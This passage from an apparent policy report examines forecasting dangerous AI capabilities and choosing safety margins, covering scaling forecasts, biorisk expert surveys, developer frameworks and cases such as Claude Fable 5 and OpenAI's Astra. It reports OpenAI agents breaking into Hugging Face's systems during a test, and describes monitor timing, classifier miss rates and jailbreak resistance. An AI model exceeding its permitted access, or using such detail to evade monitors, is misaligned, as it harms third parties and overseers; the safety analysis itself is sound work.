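4. They fitted a curve to show how that point moved as the amount of data shrank, and extended it to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The researchers fitted the curve using models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. They could predict where the ability would appear on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from models trained with 4.3 times less compute. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The method could not predict as far ahead on tests of grammar (2.3 times) and common sense (1.9 times).

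*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, the factor of 4.3 gives about 19 months of warning and the factor of 1.9 gives about eight. Better training methods would shorten both, because a model would need less compute to reach the same loss.

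Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a harder programming test. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to check the prediction.

The method is also harder to use for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators need examples of the task to fine-tune on, and collecting good examples of weapons work would itself be hazardous. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which may have to combine many skills. But evaluators learn something useful even if the long-range prediction fails. If a few hundred examples give a small model the ability, anyone with its weights and those examples could do the same.

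Later work has predicted loss much further ahead. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method from Brandfonbrener and colleagues that predicts a model's loss at up to about 20 times the training compute. But loss is easier to predict than ability, and a developer would still have to work out what a model with that loss could do.

### Trends across many models

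Fine-tuning a series of models requires access to saved versions of them, which outside researchers rarely have for the most advanced models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used the published scores of about 100 models from many developers. Three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation in scores on a set of standard tests, and one general factor explained nearly 80%. Developers differed in how efficiently they turned training compute into these factors, but models with similar factors performed similarly on harder tasks.

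Ruan and colleagues fitted the relationship on 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and tested it on 30 models trained with more. It accurately predicted several abilities that other researchers had described as emergent. They also published their predictions before newer models came out, then checked them four months later on 20 models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions for the emergent abilities held up well.

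Researchers predicted GPT-4's average scores as an agent on two collections of tasks, using only results from weaker models. This is encouraging, but they tested the predictions on only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection and on GPT-4 alone for the other. The method also needs the new model's scores on some general tests, so it can predict one ability from another but can't by itself predict when a model will have either.

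Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the scores of the best models. They tested each one on data from 38 models, using older models to predict the scores of newer ones. The best method used a model's release date to predict a general ability factor, then used that factor to predict the test score, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. The error rose to nearly 10 points when they replaced the factor with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers.

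They then used the ratings, which were available for more models, to forecast how well agents would do by January 2026:

| Test | Simple agent software | Best public agent software |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |

If a threshold were set at 80% on the software test, the forecast would place agents above or below it in the same month, depending on how much work people put into elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues suspected that the gap was smaller on Cybench because people had so far put little effort into that benchmark. They also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for gains from letting models work longer. AISI has since found that these gains are large for recent models on cyber tasks.

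### Predicting from tests that models already pass

Scores on saturated tests no longer show how fast models are improving. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether the way a model solves easy tasks can reveal how well it would do on harder ones. The researchers, some from AISI, showed a language model pairs of records of correctly solved tasks and asked it which record came from the more capable model. They used older models as a reference to predict the abilities of models released in the following six months.

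For models from late 2025 and early 2026, this cut the prediction error by a factor of 5.3 compared with a baseline that used only the saturated scores. That baseline was weak because it assumed that each new model would be as capable as the average older one. Even so, across the half-year periods from early 2024 to early 2026, the judges did no better than the baseline in four of ten tests in mathematics and science. They also underestimated the first models trained to reason at length, which appeared in early 2025.

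That failure matters for safety because a new training method is one of the most likely reasons a model would cross a threshold early. The method also needs fairly complete records. When the researchers removed the models' reasoning from the records, the error in coding, cybersecurity and science became three to four times as large. Many developers keep this reasoning private, so outside evaluators may get less accurate results.

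### What experts expected for biological risk

People can also forecast abilities directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Of the experts, 27 specialised in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025.

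The median expert put the risk at 0.3% per year. The participants then estimated the risk in 2028 if AI models had reached certain abilities by early 2026. For models that matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, five times the baseline. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

Most experts expected the abilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most participants did not expect a model to match the top virology team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey, in a test that the institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The institute thought models could probably also perform strongly on long-form questions about creating biological threats, another of the abilities in the study.

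The experts were very wrong about timing, but that doesn't mean the annual risk is now 1.5%. They were imagining AI that had advanced much faster than they expected, and they may have assumed it would also be better at tasks the test doesn't cover. A later trial by Hong and colleagues found no sign that mid-2025 models helped novices complete the main sequence of laboratory tasks, so a high score on the virology test may translate into less practical help than the experts assumed.

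Safeguards also lowered the estimates considerably. The median expert estimated that the annual risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. That fell to 0.4% if developers kept model weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 30 generalist forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. They predicted the results of a later laboratory trial with novices and recorded in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. This makes it harder for forecasters to explain away a surprising result and gives a developer some idea beforehand of which results should change its plans.

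## How far below the danger level should protections begin?

A developer that waits for proof that a model is dangerous will probably act too late, because tests are imprecise and protections take time to build. It can instead begin protections while the model appears below the danger level. The safety margin is the gap between the level that triggers protections and the level believed dangerous. A wider margin protects against more unpleasant surprises, but it also means restricting more models that would have done no harm.

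### When are protections worth their cost?

Suppose protections cost C whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. If it is dangerous, they prevent an expected loss of L. A developer that puts the probability of danger at p can expect the protections to save p × L, so they are worth their cost when p × L is greater than C. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

begin protections when p > C/L

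If C is $10 million and L is $1 billion, the developer should begin protections once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. L includes only the loss that the protections would prevent. If a dangerous model would do $1.25 billion of harm and the protections would stop 80% of it, L is $1 billion.

The rule can justify protecting a model that is very probably safe. In the earlier example of a rule-out test, a model that failed despite thorough elicitation still had about a 2% chance of having the dangerous ability. If C/L is 1%, protections should begin at a 1% chance, so this model would need them.

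L is very hard to estimate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, on safety tests of that model, calls its estimates of harm from weapons scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritize. Protections should begin at 10% if the true L is 100, but at 0.1% if it is 10,000.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. A developer pays most of the cost of protections, while other people would suffer most of the harm. If the developer expected to bear only 50 of the 1,000 in losses, it would be in the developer's own interest to wait until the probability of danger reached 20%. This is an argument for giving regulators some say in where protections begin.

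### Adding up the margin

To use the rule, a developer has to turn a probability into a level of ability at which to act. The margin between that level and the danger level has to cover three things that could make a model dangerous even if it tested below the danger level: enhancements people add after the test, growth in ability before the next test, and error in the test itself.

All three can be measured in effective compute, which counts both the computation used to train a model and improvements in training methods. If a new method gives the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles. Because increases multiply, we can add them up by counting doublings. A fourfold increase is two doublings, and a fivefold increase is about 2.3.

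Suppose a developer expects later enhancements to bring a fivefold compute-equivalent gain and effective compute to grow fourfold before the next test. Suppose also that its test errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling. To keep the chance of danger below 1%, it needs to allow for an error of about 2.3 standard deviations, or 1.2 doublings.

| What the margin covers | Factor | Doublings |
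|---|---|---|
| Enhancements after the test | 5 | 2.3 |
| Growth until the next test | 4 | 2.0 |
| Measurement error | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 45 | 5.5 |

This developer should begin protections when its model has 1/45 of the effective compute at the danger level. If its evaluators have already tested the model with the best tools available, the first row needs to cover only what people might invent or build later, so the margin can be smaller.

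The second row assumes that a developer stops training when its model reaches the trigger and waits until the protections are ready. A developer that intends to keep training while it builds them also has to add the growth during that time. Another fourfold increase would raise the total from 45 to about 180.

The margin depends heavily on how accurate the tests are. The next table gives the total margin for different values of C/L, with the same allowances for enhancement and growth.

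| C/L | Error of half a doubling | Error of two doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 | 120 |
| 1% | 45 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 58 | 1,450 |

A hundredfold disagreement about C/L changes the margin by a factor of 12 when tests are inaccurate, but by less than a factor of two when they are accurate. Developers and regulators may never agree on the value of L, but with better tests their disagreement would affect the margin much less.

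### Anthropic's fourfold tests and sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used a fixed margin of this kind. The company designed its tests to trigger slightly below the capability level it was worried about, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the two. It planned to test again each time effective compute rose fourfold. If a model triggered the tests before the matching protections were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's training and deployment.

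In the worst case the scheme allowed for, a model would fall just short of the trigger in one test and reach four times that level by the next. Because the danger level was six times the trigger, the model would still be below it by a factor of 1.5. Anthropic wanted that margin so that training could continue safely during testing.

The scheme therefore left almost no margin for an enhancement that the tests had missed. If effective compute grew fourfold and someone then added agent software worth another factor of 5, the model would perform like one trained with 20 times the effective compute at the trigger, which is more than three times the danger level. Testing twice as often would not have been enough, because a twofold rise and a fivefold enhancement would still bring the model to 10 times the trigger level, which is also past the danger level.

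This example is somewhat unfair to the policy. Effective compute already included improvements in training methods, and Anthropic expected its tests to involve fine-tuning, so a fivefold gain from either might already have been counted. The company also planned to repeat its tests every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools, though new agent software can appear the week after a test. Most enhancements improve only a narrow set of skills, but those may be all an attacker needs.

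By 2026 Anthropic had stopped relying on a fixed buffer of this kind and built its policy around Risk Reports, in which it presents its evidence and argues that the overall risk from its models is acceptable. This lets Anthropic consider much more than training compute, including staff surveys and expert ratings, but it also makes the margin harder to check. An outsider could compare a sixfold buffer with a fivefold enhancement and see that something was wrong, but can't easily check a judgement based on a dozen kinds of evidence.

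### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind (2024) began with a similar scheme. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with an "adequate safety buffer" to cover the time between tests. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took this to mean a buffer of at least a factor of 6. With a smaller buffer, a model could cross the danger level between two tests, and a buffer of exactly 6 would leave no extra margin.

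In its February 2025 edition, Google DeepMind planned to test its most powerful models "regularly" and used the term alert threshold for the result that triggers a closer look. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April edition, works as follows:

1. Evaluators test a new frontier model before its first external release. They test later versions again if these have meaningful new abilities that could undermine the case for considering the risk acceptable.
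2. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which the company sets "marginally earlier" than the critical capability level. Reaching it means that the model or a successor might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
3. If a model reaches the alert threshold, internal experts, with outside ones as needed, assess how close it is to the critical level and how much risk it poses.
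4. The company then draws up a response plan, which usually involves stronger security and limits on use. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead move the alert threshold.

The alert threshold mainly leaves room for capabilities to grow before the next test. Google DeepMind tries to deal with enhancements separately, by giving the model the agent software and computing time that people are likely to use with it. The company says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate.

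But the 2026 edition gives no figure for the buffer, so outsiders can't tell whether "marginally earlier" means a factor of 1.5 or 10. If effective compute grows fourfold between assessments, a factor of 1.5 would be far too small. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found similar vagueness across the industry when they assessed twelve companies' frameworks against practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

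Leaving out a number has some merit, because developers now get much of their progress from tools and longer reasoning. Effective compute captures these gains poorly, so a precise multiple of it could give false confidence. Google DeepMind could still state the score that triggers an alert, the score it would consider dangerous, and the growth it expects between them. Outsiders could then check whether the alert came early enough.

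Google gives one good reason for using different margins for different dangers. Other people may put much more effort into getting dangerous abilities out of a model than Google's own evaluators do, so its tests need to be cautious. Google doesn't expect this for AI research, because few groups would try harder than Google to speed up that work. It can also check whether its own AI research has accelerated. The allowance for missed enhancements can therefore be smaller for automated research than for weapons or cyberattacks.

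### The safety margin in the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes a safety margin compulsory for the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Signatories must include a margin when they decide whether the risk from a model is acceptable, and must take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

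- The sources of risk, for example because a model's abilities improve after the assessment. This corresponds to the enhancement and growth in our sum.
- The assessment itself, for example because evaluators didn't do enough to elicit the model's abilities. Signatories can also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
- The safeguards, because people may get around them or switch them off.

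A developer can estimate its measurement error from the accuracy of its past assessments. If its last four were too low by 0, 1, 1 and 2 doublings, it should raise its next estimate by one doubling, the average error, and then allow for the spread around that average.

Our sum leaves out safeguard failure because it only determines when protections should begin. Once a model is above the trigger, its safety depends on how well those protections work. If safeguards stop 95% of misuse in tests but only 80% after attackers learn to evade them, 20% of misuse gets through, four times the 5% the developer expected.

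The code also requires a company to act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that the risk from a model will soon be unacceptable. The company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

The code calls for a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk but doesn't specify its size. Before a company puts a model on the market, though, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes details of the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would fail. The report must also describe the techniques the company plans to use to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office can therefore assess whether the margin is large enough to cover those plans, which readers of a public framework usually can't do.

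### Safety cases and safety factors

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) examines how a developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The developer can strengthen this argument by showing that the model fails at much easier versions of the dangerous task, or at parts of it.

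For example, suppose a developer worries that a model could attack a well-defended network on its own. It could test the model on four tasks of increasing difficulty: finding a flaw in a short program, exploiting that flaw, breaking into a simulated network with no defenders, and breaking into one with active defenders. A model that can do only the first task is further below the danger level than one that can do the first three. But the gaps between tasks may be very unequal, so counting the tasks doesn't measure how much effort it would take to move from one to the next.

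Clymer and colleagues think this kind of argument needs a large margin because evaluators are unlikely to find the best agent software for any given task. A developer could use a smaller margin if it followed progress in agent software and withdrew the model when it became dangerous, but this works only if nobody else has the weights. The argument will eventually stop working, because a model that could automate half of all mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Its developer would then have to argue that its safeguards were sufficient.

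Engineers use a similar allowance called a safety factor, which is the load that would break a part divided by the greatest load it is meant to carry. A cable that breaks at 10 tonnes and carries at most 2 has a safety factor of 5. That factor covers weak steel, unexpectedly heavy loads and mistakes in the calculations, without the engineer having to predict which will occur. A safety margin for AI is useful for the same reason.

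The analogy with cables fails in several ways. Engineers can pull sample cables until they break, but nobody can let models cause mass harm to find out where the danger level is. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, while some harms from AI could be too large or irreversible for that. Unlike the load on a cable, a model's capabilities can also increase sharply when an outsider writes new software for it. Attackers will also search for the weakest point in a model's protections, whereas the weather doesn't search for the weakest point in a cable.

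Engineers also protect against failure by adding a second part that can take over from the first. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a car's brake cable, which might snap too rarely to fail in testing but will eventually snap once many cars are on the road. Layers of safeguards can work the same way. If two layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. But if one trick defeats both, they could both fail 10% of the time, and the second layer would add nothing.

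### What wide margins cost: the case of Claude Fable 5

Making a cable stronger than necessary usually takes only some extra steel, whereas a wide safety margin for AI can keep people from useful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a case in which this drawback was large. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it had found that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. When a classifier detected a biology question, the system passed it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

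Anthropic knew that this would affect many legitimate users, including people trying to understand a lab result or study for a biology course. In August 2026 it introduced a more precise classifier, which cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests. This suggests that the company later considered most of the questions redirected by the first version safe for the stronger model to answer.

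The remaining blocks mainly affect specialists. Fable 5 still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so biologists and drug developers can't use it for their work. Their requests are hard to separate from dangerous ones. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic believes AI could do more good in biology and medicine than in any other field, so the model's most valuable uses are among those it blocks.

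The C/L rule, applied to each question, explains why a classifier might block so much. If answering a harmful question would do a million times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the classifier should block any question with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Nearly all the questions it blocked would then be harmless. Passing blocked questions to a weaker model, which can still answer many of them, reduces the damage from mistaken blocks and makes broad blocking easier to justify.

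Anthropic could instead have held the model back until it had a better classifier. It estimates that this would have delayed general access by weeks or months, including for users with no interest in biology. The broad block therefore probably caused less disruption overall than a delay would have, but most of that disruption fell on users interested in biology.

More precise safeguards can also justify starting protections earlier. Suppose the new classifier reduced C from 10 to 1.5, in proportion to the fall in blocked questions. With L still at 1,000, protections would be worthwhile at a 0.15% chance of danger instead of 1%. The true reduction in C was probably smaller, because the classifier still blocks professional researchers, who may lose far more from each block than other users do.

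### False alarms and moving thresholds

A developer that follows the C/L rule should expect many false alarms. If C/L is 1% and the developer acts each time the probability of danger reaches 1%, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be for models that aren't dangerous. There is a 90% chance that the first ten alarms will all be false. Staff and users who see ten false alarms may well ignore the next one, even though the developer was right to act every time.

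It also isn't always clear which alarms were false, because when safeguards prevent an attack, the result can look the same as if nobody had been able to carry one out. A developer can protect its credibility by publishing the probability behind each alarm. Ten false alarms at 1% each are no reason to doubt its judgement, but if it had put each of them at 50%, the chance of all ten being false would be only about one in 1,000.

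Wide margins also increase the pressure to move the threshold, because a developer is more likely to have a valuable model inside them. Companies have already rewritten thresholds as their models approached them. Google DeepMind's option to move an alert threshold is sensible if a test proves too easy, but a company could also use it to avoid an expensive response. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and warned that outsiders can't easily tell a weaker commitment from a reasonable correction unless the company explains the change. The EU code requires signatories to record how and why they changed their frameworks.

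These problems are a reason not to impose the most expensive protections far below the danger level. They are a weaker reason to avoid all early protections, since some cost very little.

### Graded responses

A developer can apply the C/L rule to each protection separately. Suppose the package that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 1,000 has three parts, and that the losses they prevent don't overlap:

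| Protection | Cost | Loss prevented if the model is dangerous | Begin when the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent tests and closer monitoring of use | 0.2 | 200 | 0.1% |
| Stronger security for the weights | 1.8 | 300 | 0.6% |
| Blocking risky subjects for unverified users | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

If the developer introduced all three protections together, they would begin at 1%. Introducing them separately allows monitoring to begin when the danger is ten times less likely, and lets users keep full access for longer. In practice the protections overlap, so the developer should calculate what each one adds to those already in place.

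Access can also vary between users. The EU code lists gradual release as a possible safeguard, beginning with vetted users and expanding as the company learns how people use the model. Anthropic's verification programme gives life scientists access to some models with fewer restrictions on biology, though the company's August description of the programme doesn't list Fable 5 among them. With verification, a wide margin obstructs less legitimate work, because the people most likely to need the blocked abilities can apply to use them.

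Google DeepMind's 2026 framework also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is "significant" but less than "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, explains how these differ from alert thresholds. An alert threshold warns that a model may be approaching a critical level, while a tracked level marks an ability that is already dangerous to a lesser degree and calls for its own proportionate protections. The post welcomes the change but notes that the tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the framework doesn't clearly distinguish. If nobody can tell which level a model has reached, the extra level will do little to help a developer choose a response.

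### Warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2

A June 2026 proposal on the online forum LessWrong would base earlier warnings on things that evaluators can measure. *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an AI-generated article on gentic.news, summarises it. The proposal starts from Anthropic's decision to introduce protections related to CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even though it had concluded that they fell short of the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic had no rule for when to do this, so outsiders couldn't predict whether it would do the same for another model.

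The proposal argues that thresholds such as CB-2 make it too easy to conclude that a model is below them. Showing that a model has crossed CB-2 requires evidence that it can help with nearly the whole process of developing a weapon, which evaluators can't ethically test from beginning to end. They can show that it hasn't by pointing to just one step that the model can't do or that nobody has tested.

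A single impossible step stops the whole process, so it can be good evidence that a model is safe. But evaluators need to show, by testing, that the step is impossible for the people they are worried about.

The proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 and have developers add warning levels between them for progress on particular obstacles. Evaluators could measure how much faster people complete a stand-in task with the model, or how often an expert has to correct the model's work. The developer would decide in advance which results should trigger stronger protections. If a model reached one of these levels, the developer would have to justify not responding, rather than wait for proof that the model was dangerous.

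Anthropic's crop-disease exercise, in which generalists nearly matched specialists, shows how this could work. Anthropic could have announced beforehand that if the generalists scored within 10% of the specialists, it would monitor related requests more closely and repeat the exercise with more teams. A result from only five teams would be a poor reason to block all plant biology requests. But closer monitoring and a larger exercise are much less drastic, so even a small chance that the result was real could justify them.

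## What have developers done when a model came close?

Since early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each had to decide what to do with a model that might have been near or over a threshold, without tests that could settle the question. In most cases they strengthened protections without waiting for proof, but some had their protections more ready than others. They seldom established afterwards whether the model had crossed the threshold.

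### From "on the cusp" to High in biology

When OpenAI released deep research in February 2025, it rated the tool's biological risk as Medium. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the tool could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but a High rating required meaningful help to novices. Several tests suggested that OpenAI's models in general, not just deep research, were "on the cusp" of giving novices such help, and OpenAI expected them to cross the threshold "in the near future".

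At the time, OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was Medium or lower. A High rating would have delayed deep research unless OpenAI could show that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, so the company had a commercial reason to prefer Medium. But it openly described its test results as a lower bound and began investing more in safeguards and harder tests.

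Four months later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned that the company expected upcoming models to reach High. OpenAI was still investing in laboratory studies of how much models help novices, but it didn't wait for the results before adding protections. It had already put early versions of these protections on o3, which it considered below High. This gave it a chance to improve its detection systems and fix problems in its human review process while a failure would have done less damage.

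ChatGPT agent, released that July, combined deep research's skill at finding information with the ability to operate a browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives mixed evidence about its abilities in biology:

- On 350 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. But all of them, including GPT-4o, already beat the average human score of 40%.
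- On 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates, who scored 42%.
- On ten hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.
- Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They also found mistakes that could cost a moderately experienced person months of work and thousands of dollars.

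OpenAI concluded it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High anyway. Earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and the agent was somewhat better. Each recent gain looked minor, but OpenAI believed that several together could take a model over the threshold.

OpenAI protected the agent in layers. It trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to avoid detailed instructions on biology that has both harmful and legitimate uses. With this training alone, the model answered safely 87.9% of the time on a set of difficult prompts from experts. A fast classifier checked all traffic for biology and passed anything it found to a slower reasoning model, which could block the answer. In separate tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of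 the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set.

If those figures applied to the same requests and the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of the difficult requests would get a dangerous answer past all three. The two monitors would together miss about a fifth of dangerous exchanges, so someone who attempted three would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding detection every time. Detection matters because OpenAI expected an attacker to need help over weeks or months, and it could ban people it caught. But a universal jailbreak, which gets past the protections on many questions, might defeat all the layers repeatedly, so OpenAI also offered a bounty to researchers who found one.

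The monitors also interfered with legitimate work. About 35% of what the reasoning model flagged in the difficult set was harmless. OpenAI had accepted more false alarms so that it would miss fewer dangerous exchanges, and it was building an access programme for vetted biologists.

In February 2026 OpenAI was still "treating" new models as High in biology without saying that they had definitely reached that level. Once every new model received the protections anyway, the company had little practical need to find out whether ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold.

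### Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3

Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, two months before ChatGPT agent's release. It released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required these protections unless Anthropic could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3, but had warned that models soon might.

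The new safeguards used classifiers to check requests and answers for signs that someone was using the model through an extended process of weapons development. Anthropic did not design them to block single facts that were already easy to look up. Its early tests suggested that the classifiers could make jailbreaks much less successful with only a moderate increase in computing costs.

Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop people from stealing the model weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that stored them. If a model's weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes per second, copying them would take about 28 hours, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic described its transfer limits as preliminary and said it still had work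 to do against sophisticated insiders.

By acting early, Anthropic could test and improve its protections before it was sure it needed them. It also said it might remove or adjust them if it later found Opus 4 was below the threshold. Instead, ASL-3 protections became its minimum for models at CB-1, and it now treats its most capable models as having reached that level. That doesn't show that Opus 4 had reached CB-1 in May 2025, although the company's uplift trial had given some reason for concern.

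### Gemini 2.5 Pro and an early warning

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds let it respond without treating a model as dangerous. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company found that the model had reached the alert threshold for the first critical level in cybersecurity, which concerns significant help with high-impact attacks. It judged the model to be still below the critical level but thought a later version might reach it within a few months, so it planned to test more often and speed up its work on protections.

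Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, also reached the alert threshold, and Google again judged that it was below the critical level. That is consistent with the earlier warning, which said only that a model might reach the critical level. But the two models are hard to compare unless Google also reports how far each was from that level. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been one-tenth of the way from the alert threshold to the critical level and Gemini 3 Pro nine-tenths, their official status would have been the same.

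### GPT-5.3-Codex and High in cybersecurity

OpenAI also gave advance notice in cybersecurity. It judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, was very capable but below the High threshold, and predicted that its models would cross that threshold "in the near future". It repeated both statements for the next model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, and that it intended to set up an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders.

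OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity when it released the model in February 2026. As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it acted because it "cannot rule out the possibility". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less cautious, calling it the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Readers could easily take this to mean that testing had confirmed it.

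OpenAI's protections included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring, and vetted access to advanced abilities. The company also used intelligence about known attackers to find misuse. By August it had assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. This suggests OpenAI was right to prepare in February, even if GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly below the threshold.

### Astra and the Critical level

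In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models and data. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If so, the weak point was OpenAI's own research environment. Protections designed mainly to stop customers from misusing a model did little to stop the company's own agents.

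Astra was a separate model and took no part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on August 6, based on test results from the previous few days, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and announced this the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) emphasised that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

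OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for its weights. The company also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

OpenAI had already slowed some of its research because of the Hugging Face attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions, on the latest models it planned to release. That pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. Many other tasks also stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems.

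Before the attack, OpenAI had monitored the research it considered most dangerous, but not every test or training run in which a model used tools. Its new system examined the model's internal activity as it produced each token and passed possible problems to more thorough automated checks. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system detected a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A model could therefore continue for up to an hour after the first detection. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

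In its February 2025 card, OpenAI summarised its rule for a Critical cyber model, which was to halt development until adequate safeguards existed. In August 2026 it stopped the work that failed its new requirements and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. This followed the earlier rule only if those controls were adequate for a Critical model. OpenAI had no complete standard, agreed in advance, for judging the controls, because it was still working out its requirements for Astra when it had to decide which work could continue.

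On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, this time with much stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of developing attacks from known software flaws, but answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and, while taking it, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

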